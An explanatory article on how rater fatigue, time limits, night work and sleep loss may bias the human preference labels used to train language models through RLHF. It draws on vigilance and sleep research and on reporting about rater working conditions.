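# How rater fatigue and time pressure distort human preference data for training

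## How preference labels are collected and used

Human preference data are records of which AI-generated response a person, called a rater, judged better. Developers use these records to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Many raters are contractors who work from home for an outside vendor and read chatbot answers for hours, often with a timer running.

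Raters are sometimes tired, short of sleep or rushed, and any of these can change what they choose. The training process receives only the choice, so unless someone has kept other records, a label made at the end of a long evening can't be told apart from one made by a rested rater in the morning. Few researchers have run experiments on preference raters, so the case that fatigue and time pressure distort the data relies heavily on studies of other kinds of labelling, other professions and laboratory tasks, and on the mathematics of training.

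### From two responses to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a certain blood-pressure drug. The model generates two responses. Response A is short and describes the interaction correctly. Response B is twice as long, neatly formatted, and gets the interaction wrong halfway down. A rater reads the prompt and both responses, consults the developer's instructions, and marks the one she thinks is better. Her choice, stored with the prompt and both responses, is a preference label.

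Developers ask raters to compare answers because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters often use a graded scale. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point version in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so a rater who could see no difference still had to pick a side. Training then usually reduces the rating to A or B, so a confident judgment counts the same as a guess. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the alternative.

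The next step turns a large stock of labels into a scoring rule. A reward model is a language model that developers have altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 points more than B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. If the difference is only 0.3, the chance is about 57%, not much better than a coin toss. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

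Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each label for A pushes r_A up and r_B down in proportion to the probability that the formula had given to B, which was 12% in the first example and 43% in the second. A label that the reward model already predicted with high probability therefore changes the scores little.

The formula also allows for disagreement among careful raters. When two responses differ by 0.3 points, it predicts that 43 of 100 raters will choose the weaker one, and all 43 may have read carefully. One surprising label is therefore poor evidence that a rater was tired or careless.

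Finally, the developer trains the policy, the language model that will produce responses for users. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No human reads most of these responses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, but they use the same formula. Either way, a limited number of human choices shapes how the model responds to a vast number of prompts that no rater saw.

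The labels also have to arrive on time, because comparisons help most when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, at around $500,000 for a smaller deal, and says the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Some of the time pressure in labeling therefore comes from the training schedule.

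### Random and directional error

A rater's mistakes can be random or directional, and the two kinds do different damage. Random errors don't systematically favour either response, while directional errors favour responses with some feature, such as length.

If two responses are equally good but one is longer, careful raters would show no preference for length and choose the longer one half the time. If raters stop reading in one judgment out of five and choose at random in those cases, the longer response still wins 50% of the time and the reward model learns nothing about length. If they instead choose whichever response looks more substantial, the longer one wins 60% of the time, because it gets half of the careful judgments and all of the careless ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.4 for length alone.

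Random error also weakens the preference signal. If careful raters would choose the better response 80% of the time, choosing at random in one judgment out of five lowers that figure to 74% and shrinks the gap between the two scores from 1.39 to 1.05. The better response still scores higher, and the developer can buy more labels to measure the smaller gap precisely. When the error is directional, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference.

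Preference data already contain biases of this kind. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, good openings, and responses that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. How much harm fatigue and haste do depends largely on whether they add random errors or strengthen biases like these.

### Where human comparisons remain in use

By 2026, human comparison is one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct or whether code runs, and developers can reward the policy directly for passing. For other tasks, they ask another AI model to compare answers. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the ratio of human to AI preference data used to train the latest models. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect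 them.

AI developers still use human judgment. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe hundreds of OpenAI contractors who work on real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated responses. Under the guidelines, responses should be accurate and written in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. No automatic check can settle whether a response is suitably warm or too sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

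Much of the newer spending pays for written grading criteria rather than ratings. An investigation by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming dependable. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, which developers can use to grade responses. On one project at Mercor, a company that supplies such professionals, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria, spending several hours on each task. Research on quick repeated comparisons applies less directly to this work, but a tired writer can still leave out a criterion, which affects every response graded against the list.

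### Who the raters are and how they work

Pay in AI training work ranges from cents per task to hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer a civil rights attorney that rate to teach and grade models. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) puts specialist rates at $100 an hour or more. Pay also varies widely between employers for similar work. In the typical category, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertised rates for US residents in early December 2026.

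Generalist raters earn far less. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, down from 1,800 in January of that year. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. One super rater graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted instructions. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, is responsible for working conditions. Complaints about pace in this workforce date back to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a 2023 Bloomberg investigation in which people reviewing Bard's answers described working at breakneck speed for as little as $14 an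 hour.

The fullest figures on time limits come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The researchers surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of that group, or at least a third of all respondents, felt that the allotted time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. A tight limit can therefore change which prompts receive labels, as well as the choices raters make.

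The survey may well overrepresent workers with grievances, because the organisers tested the questionnaire on union members and then recruited through social media and worker networks. The published shares combine respondents who rated chatbot responses with others who did search evaluation, writing and content moderation. The survey recorded how workers felt about their time limits but did not measure their accuracy.

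In interviews, a former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described five-minute tasks that involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour, and a worker who had not finished earned nothing for that hour. A rater at Telus, another Google vendor, described the same incentive in video moderation, where someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five. Another contractor recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

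Some workers had accuracy targets as well as speed targets. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate. A GlobalLogic worker in the survey described the same target for rating AI responses, and said the guidelines did not cover many of the responses that came up. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

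Under these pressures, some raters use AI to make part of the judgment. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something and finish in five minutes, instead of spending an hour on research. By contrast, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools. In such cases, labels that developers buy as human judgments may come partly from a model.

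Reliable figures on session length are harder to find. Survey respondents worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, but 66% also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 55% had at least one other job. Raters may therefore be tired before their first comparison of the day. There is little evidence on the length of pairwise comparison sessions beyond single cases. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who compared two answers at a time for about five hours a day, over roughly three days. Dzieza's investigation follows a woman whom Mercor invited to rate chatbot conversations against several criteria. The introductory call began at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. She accepted because she had just lost an earlier project without warning, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

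The harshest accounts of working conditions come from other kinds of labelling. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes a Kenyan image labeller who said people worked 20 hours a day, and a Venezuelan who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage and that workers can break off a task whenever they choose. The Kenyan workers in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) labelled toxic text. None of these people were choosing the better of two responses, so their hours cannot be used to infer those of preference raters.

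Vendors may hold much better information. Mercor has its workers install monitoring software, which Dzieza identifies as Insightful. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, in enough detail for researchers to replay a whole work session as video. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that the company says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Records that detailed would let a vendor see when a rater had been working for hours or had begun to answer faster than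 anyone could read.

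## Loss of attention during a long session

A record showing that a rater has worked for three hours is useful only if long sessions make judgments worse. Psychologists have studied long sessions since the Second World War, mostly by having people watch a display and press a button when they see a rare event. They have distinguished several ways attention can fail. None of this research used preference raters, and some of its best-supported findings depend on task features that preference comparisons lack.

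### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the laboratory version of the job that Mackworth built. A pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the participant had to report each skip.

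Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting occasional targets as time on task increases the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

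Klein and Feltmate write that urging people to concentrate had no effect, but Shalev reports that it helped in one of two conditions. In that condition, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. In the other, the experimenter warned participants beforehand to be on high alert during a certain period, which made no difference. Klein and Feltmate count the telephone call as an interruption, which may explain the disagreement.

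Jane Mackworth (1965), in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, gives figures for a similar task, in which people watched a moving clock hand for pauses of about a sixth of a second. One group caught 70% of the pauses in the first ten minutes, 45% in the third ten minutes and 44% in the last ten minutes of the hour, so nearly all of the loss came in the first half hour. In some later experiments the decline began within five minutes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual participants often do not follow the smooth curve seen in groups.

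### Three ways to miss a target

A falling detection rate alone does not show why people are missing more targets. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance. Analyzing false alarms as well, when someone reports a target that is not there, helps identify the cause.

Suppose a checker reads statements from a chatbot one at a time and flags those that contain an error. Each statement gives her some degree of suspicion. False statements arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some true statements look odd and some false ones look fine. She flags a statement when her suspicion passes a certain level, her response criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that false and true statements arouse, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate both quantities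 from the share of targets she reports (the hit rate, H) and the share of non-targets she reports (the false-alarm rate, F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher c means a stricter criterion.

When she starts work, the checker flags 84% of the false statements and 16% of the true ones. An hour later she flags only 69% of the false ones. Three different changes could produce that fall:

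| State of the checker | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| She tells true from false less well | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| She needs more evidence before flagging | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| She passes over 18% of statements unread | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The last row describes lapses, judgments made without attending to the content. When this checker reads a statement, she judges it as well as before, but the formulas give a lower d′ and a stricter criterion because they assume she considered every statement. Klein and Feltmate point out that researchers cannot easily tell periods of inattention from a combination of the other two changes.

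False alarms also have to be common enough to measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if an observer makes almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion cannot noticeably lower the number. Only the hits fall, and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Most vigilance experiments produce very few false alarms, which is one reason psychologists have argued for sixty years about what the decrement is.

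### The dispute over sensitivity

The argument began in 1963 with two experiments that supported opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers adopt a stricter criterion as time passes. Their evidence was weak at first because detections had not fallen in that experiment. In 1965 they showed observers a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked whether it was slightly brighter than usual, and whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall, but observers grew more reluctant to report doubtful signals.

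Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked observers to detect pauses in a moving clock hand and found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to pick one of the alternatives, so a general reluctance to say "yes" could not affect the result. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses is also a forced choice, so this result applies more directly to preference labels than most of the literature does. Lapses could also explain the fall, however, because an observer who was not looking would pick the wrong alternative more often.

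One objection to the finding was that a clock hand moves continuously, so the number of opportunities for a false alarm depends on how the researcher divides up the time. In her 1965 paper, Mackworth recalculated d′ with intervals of five seconds and of a sixth of a second, and the decline hardly changed. In the group whose detections fell from 70% to 44%, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% in both the first and the last ten minutes, whereas a stricter criterion alone should have lowered it.

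Researchers then tried to reconcile the results by looking at the event rate, the number of items an observer has to judge per minute. In a 1979 experiment, Raja Parasuraman played sounds at 15 or 30 per minute. Some listeners had to detect a tone within a burst of noise. Others had to detect when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which required remembering the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only when the task required memory and the rate was fast, while the criterion became stricter in all four conditions. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies, Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most kinds of task, including some slow ones.

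Many of those losses may have come from having too few false alarms to measure. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For some participants they mixed in names of other animals, which people often reported by mistake. With enough false alarms to measure, the criterion shifted and sensitivity held steady. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the reasoning and the method in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* (2017). *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), a replication, reproduced the original result with corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones.

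A better method varies how obvious the target is and plots how often people report it at each strength. If the criterion becomes stricter, the curve moves sideways. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep, and if people lapse more often, they miss even the most obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found all three changes. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used it with 356 people under conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity, with 40 noisy images a minute. They found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a poorly specified model.

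The recent evidence therefore favours stricter criteria and lapses as the usual causes. Before the 2026 results, Klein and Feltmate considered it a mistake to reject sensitivity loss in every situation, and the forced-choice result still supports them. But the evidence that tired people generally become worse at telling good from bad is the weakest part of this literature.

### Why attention declines

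Expectation explains part of the shift in criterion. Participants often begin a session expecting too many targets because practice rounds contain plenty of them. As the session goes on, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. On this view, a stricter criterion is a sensible adjustment to the task and has little to do with fatigue.

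Another explanation, the overload account, is that watching closely takes effort and drains a limited mental capacity. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite reports of fatigue, restlessness and headaches during vigilance tasks as evidence for it. If the account is right, rest should restore performance, and harder tasks should make performance decline faster. Variety should help only if it lightens the load. Rewards and feedback might raise performance throughout a session but should not stop it from falling.

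According to the underload account, monotony leads people to respond automatically and let their minds wander, so more varied and engaging work should help even without a rest. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third to the last, and ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy. This correlation cannot show whether mind wandering caused the errors or whether both had another cause.

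A third group of theories explains the decline as a change of priorities. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh the value of the task against other things they could be doing or thinking about, often without being aware of it. Their attention drifts when the task no longer seems worthwhile. Capacity does not run out in this model, so performance should stay steady, even without rest, as long as the task still seems worthwhile.

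A break rests the observer, interrupts the monotony and makes the task less stale all at once, so the effect of breaks cannot show why attention declines. Feedback is a better test. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students watched for a zero among similar shapes for nine minutes, in five blocks with a ten-second pause after each. During the pauses, half of the students saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished. d′ fell by 0.17 per block without this feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest cannot explain the difference, and the overload account does not obviously explain it either.

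Motivation does not fully explain the decline in attention. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which rewards improved performance only briefly. They also describe an experiment in which performance declined when the task was very easy or very demanding but held steady in between, though other researchers have not always reproduced that pattern. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in their editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, that no single theory accounts for the decline. It is therefore hard to predict whether shorter hours would protect preference labels better than more interesting prompts or timely feedback.

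### How far the findings apply to comparing texts

Unlike someone doing a vigilance task, a preference rater usually sets their own pace and has to judge every comparison instead of waiting for a rare event. These differences affect some causes of the vigilance decrement more than others.

The stricter criterion has the strongest evidence behind it but the least effect on which response a rater chooses. Someone who has grown reluctant to report a target has no reason to prefer response A to response B, though she might call more pairs a tie if the scale allows it. Lapses of attention apply more readily to preference rating. An inattentive person in Mackworth's experiment missed the target by doing nothing, but an inattentive rater still has to choose, so she guesses or relies on a surface cue, such as length or formatting, that she can see without close reading.

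The closest laboratory evidence on how common such lapses might be comes from tasks that require people to interpret symbols. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe earlier results with such tasks as wildly inconsistent. Some experiments found the usual decline in detection, some found none, and one found an improvement. In their own experiment, 180 people saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes and pressed a key if the numbers seemed to come from a set averaging 510 instead of 490. The detection rate barely changed between the first four minutes and the last four. The estimated share of lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but participants also became slightly better at judging the numbers, which partly offset the increase in lapses.

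An increase of that size would do little harm to preference data. If careful raters choose the better response 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, guessing on 5% of comparisons lowers their accuracy to 78.5%, and guessing on 7% lowers it to 77.9%. But the experiment lasted 12 minutes, so its result can't be confidently applied to people like the Outlier worker whom AlgorithmWatch described, who compared answers for about five hours a day.

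Control over pace should also protect raters. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better on vigilance tasks when they set the pace. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) suggests why. It compared performance over 40 minutes on a task that relied on memory and one that did not. Performance declined more steeply on the memory task only when the researchers imposed a cutoff and counted slower responses as errors. Eye-tracking showed growing delays between looking at the items and responding. A tiring person may therefore still reach the right answer, but take longer. With unlimited time, fatigue would mainly slow the work, but a timer could turn the delays into mistakes. This matters for raters like those in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, most of whom had to meet an average time for each task.

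Text has another advantage over a clock hand because it stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view. A rater can reread a sentence that seemed odd. But if she reads each sentence only once, she sees an error almost as briefly as an observer sees the clock hand skip a step.

Rating most resembles Mackworth's task when the rater has to find a factual error in a fluent response. Most sentences are correct, nothing marks the wrong one, and a rater who misses it gets no sign that she did. The problem remains even when people have to give an answer every time. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images and asked them to label each one "short" or "long" according to how long it stayed on the screen. One image in ten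 was long. Over successive five-minute blocks, people identified fewer of the long images because they became less willing to answer "long". Their sensitivity did not measurably change.

The shift may also be greater when errors are rarer. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, in which targets made up between 2% and 36% of the items, the criterion tightened more over time when targets were scarce. If the same holds for text, raters will become more hesitant to call something an error as models improve and make fewer errors. They will also reject fewer correct statements, so the net effect on the labels depends on whether missing an error or rejecting a correct statement does more damage.

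Missing an error can change which response a rater chooses. In the earlier example about ibuprofen, suppose that raters who notice the mistake in the long response B always choose A, while those who miss it choose B 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. If raters notice the mistake in 84% of cases, A wins about 90% of the comparisons. If they notice it in 69%, A wins about 81%. The raters' taste for length has not changed, but more of the outcomes now depend on it. A stricter criterion for reporting errors can therefore bias the labels toward longer responses, even though it does not directly favour either response.

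Rating also often combines several jobs, such as choosing a response and writing a critique. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people perform a driving task and a target-detection task together for about 12 minutes, and the declines differed between measures. Under the opportunity-cost model, attention should drift towards whichever part seems most worthwhile. For a rater, that may be the part a supervisor reads. Her fact-checking could get worse while her critiques stay fluent, so fluent critiques are poor evidence that she is still judging responses carefully.

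The half-hour time course is the riskiest finding to apply to preference rating. Peter Hancock, a critic of the field, argues that the decrement is largely a product of laboratories, where an experimenter imposes a dull monitoring task on someone with no stake in it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance, but they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time. Preference raters also have their task imposed on them, by the vendor, but they can have a stake in it because their pay can depend on the result. Records of people doing this work are needed to determine whether rating quality drops after 30 minutes, after three hours or not at all.

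## Time of day, sleep loss and night work

How tired a rater is depends only partly on time on task. Three hours of rating that start at 10:00 after a full night's sleep may produce different labels from three hours that start at 22:00 after a day at another job. Sleep researchers have good evidence on how working late after a long day affects attention. Their evidence on judgment is much weaker, and hardly any of it comes from people comparing texts.

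### The body clock and the pressure to sleep

Alertness depends on how long a person has been awake and on the time of their body clock. Pressure to sleep builds during waking hours and falls during sleep. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and promotes wakefulness at some hours and sleep at others, whether or not the person has slept. Sleep researchers call this account the two-process model.

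Early versions of the two-process model, from 1982 and 1984, put the body clock's strongest push towards wakefulness in the afternoon. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews forty years of human experiments and places this peak at about 22:00, with the low point between 05:00 and 06:00. The best evidence comes from laboratories where people live on artificial schedules, such as 28-hour days. The body clock cannot follow these schedules, so researchers eventually see nearly every combination of clock time and hours awake.

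Consider a rater who wakes at 07:00, starts a shift at 22:00 and finishes at 06:00. In the 1984 model, sleep pressure rises towards a ceiling, more slowly as it gets closer. After t hours awake, it has covered this share of the distance from its level on waking:

1 − e^(−t / 18.2)

| Clock time | Hours awake | Share of the distance to the ceiling | Clock's push towards wakefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
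| 22:00 | 15 | 56% | Highest |
| 02:00 | 19 | 65% | Falling |
| 06:00 | 23 | 72% | Lowest |

Her sleep pressure grows by less than a third during the shift, while the clock's push for wakefulness falls from its maximum to its minimum. The two processes also worsen each other's effects. Dijk describes an experiment in which people matched digits to symbols at different hours. At 22:00, even 25 hours without sleep had only a small effect. At 06:00, people who had been awake for 5 to 10 hours still did fairly well, but those who had been awake for 20 to 25 hours did very badly. The rater reaches that combination of early morning and long wakefulness just before she finishes, so checking only her first hour of labels would reveal little about the quality of her last.

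### Slower reactions and more lapses

The standard test of attention in sleep research is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* describes a version in which a participant watches a rectangle on a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a running stopwatch appears, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Researchers usually count any reaction slower than half a second as a lapse. A PVT lapse can therefore be much briefer than a rater's lapse, which spoils a whole judgment.

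In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) tested whether people can get used to short nights. Their 48 healthy adults either spent 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for two weeks or went three nights without sleep. With 4 or 6 hours in bed, performance on every task declined over the two weeks, and by the end the deficits matched those from up to two nights without sleep. The participants were largely unaware of their decline. Their ratings of sleepiness rose at first but only slightly after that, and did not differ significantly between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups.

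Across all the conditions, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night exceeds that limit by just over two hours a day, or about 30 hours in two weeks. The rater in the example passes the limit at 22:50 on her first night, although the calculation leaves out the effect of the body clock, which still strongly promotes wakefulness at that hour.

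A second experiment, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), followed 66 volunteers for a week and also found that lapses rose steadily among those who had only three hours in bed each night. One good night's sleep may not be enough to recover, since Dijk notes that some functions take several days.

*Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* (Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) is the closest laboratory match to the 22:00 shift. Its 18 participants woke at 06:00 and began a simulated night shift at 23:00. On that first night they had about three times as many PVT lapses as on day shifts, and they rated their alertness at 39 out of 100, compared with 71 by day. People therefore notice the effect of one night of lost sleep, even if they miss the gradual decline over two weeks of short nights.

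The same participants searched for a numeral 5 among mirror-image 2s. At night they spent less time on each item and were less accurate, even though they received feedback after every trial. Their sensitivity (d′) fell, which did not happen in most of the recent experiments on long sessions, although lapses can also lower the calculated d′. In an easier search task, they moved through the items faster at night but took longer to answer, because other steps, such as deciding and responding, were slower. A tired rater might likewise skim both responses and then hesitate over the choice, so her total time would look normal.

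Sleep loss impairs some people much more than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, found that these differences persist when the same people lose sleep again. Raters therefore do not all become unreliable at the same hour.

### Complex tasks hold up better

Sleep loss harms some kinds of mental work more than others. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012), Lo, Groeger and colleagues had 36 people complete two laboratory stays, one with seven nights of 10 hours in bed and one with seven nights of 6 hours. Each stay ended with about 40 hours awake. Participants took the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) and a memory test in which they compared each item with the one three places earlier.

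After six short nights, the speed of participants' slowest PVT responses was 80% of its starting level, compared with 93% after long nights. Accuracy on the memory test barely changed in either condition. On the second day without sleep, PVT speed was about half that of the day before, while memory accuracy was about 91% of its earlier level. These results suggest that complex thinking depends on more than sustained attention, since otherwise PVT speed and memory accuracy should have fallen together.

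Experienced night workers show a similar pattern. In *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers* (2019), attention and processing speed were worse when people worked against their body clocks, but simple addition was just as accurate and memory was almost unchanged. *Daily circadian misalignment impairs human cognitive performance task-dependently* (2018) simulated night work with 13 people and found that their sustained attention gradually recovered as the schedule continued. A rater may therefore do worse on her first night than on her fourth, if she sleeps enough during the day.

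Preference rating uses both kinds of ability. In the ibuprofen example, deciding which response explains the interaction more clearly resembles the complex tasks, while noticing the wrong sentence halfway down response B depends on sustained attention. Night work should therefore impair fact-checking more than judgments of clarity or style.

The lapse figures allow a rough estimate of how much night work could lower accuracy. Suppose the rater from the earlier example, who is right 78.5% of the time when she guesses on 5% of comparisons, guesses three times as often at night. Her accuracy would fall to 75.5%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a rater who drifts off for two seconds can reread the sentence.

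### Whether judgment changes with the hour

A rater who works at a bad time of day could also judge differently even while paying full attention. Bodenhausen (1990), in *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics*, proposed that people rely more on stereotypes when they are less able or willing to think a question through. Participants in one study judged how likely people were to have certain characteristics, and those in another judged students accused of misbehaviour. "Morning people" showed much more stereotypic bias in the evening, and "night people" showed more in the morning. *Night and Day, You Are the One* (Kruglanski and Pierro, 2008) found that people were more inclined to see a stranger as resembling someone they already knew when it was their worse time of day.

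If preference raters behave this way, late hours would add bias as well as random error. A morning person rating at 22:00 might rely on length or a confident tone, as Bodenhausen's participants relied on stereotypes. Evening types would have the same problem at 08:00, so moving all rating to the morning would shift the bias from one group of raters to another.

But Dickinson, Smith and McClelland (2019), in *An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments*, point out that the earlier researchers divided participants at the median score on a questionnaire about their preferred hours. Probably no more than 10% of the young adults in such samples were true morning types, so many participants were wrongly classified as morning people.

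Dickinson and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to judge criminal cases either between 14:00 and 16:00 or between 03:00 and 05:00. In the first study, 120 people kept to their assigned times. The night group was sleepier, averaging 6.4 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.4 for the day group, but the two groups' ratings of guilt did not differ.

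A second study, with 370 such people, varied the strength of the evidence and whether the accused was called a "suspect" or a "person of interest". The researchers expected sleepy participants to give more weight to the label, as a tired rater might to a surface cue. The word "suspect" raised guilt ratings by about 8 points out of 100, and strong evidence raised them by about 14. Neither effect changed significantly at night. With weak evidence, the label's effect was about 4 points smaller at night, but that difference could easily be chance. The published version of *An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments* reports the same null result across three studies.

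These results count heavily against a large effect of time of day on judgment, but they do not rule out a moderate one. Given the standard errors in the second study, the influence of strong evidence could have fallen by as much as 7 points at night or risen by as much as 5. In both studies, people with high chronic daytime sleepiness gave higher guilt ratings at night. That finding was exploratory, however, and another exploratory finding from the first study, a difference between men and women, did not replicate in the second.

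The cases also had no objectively correct verdict. Dickinson and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with correct answers, people short of sleep gave less weight to new evidence than to the background odds. Preference data contain both kinds of question, so sleep loss could affect a comparison of two medical answers without affecting a comparison of two poems.

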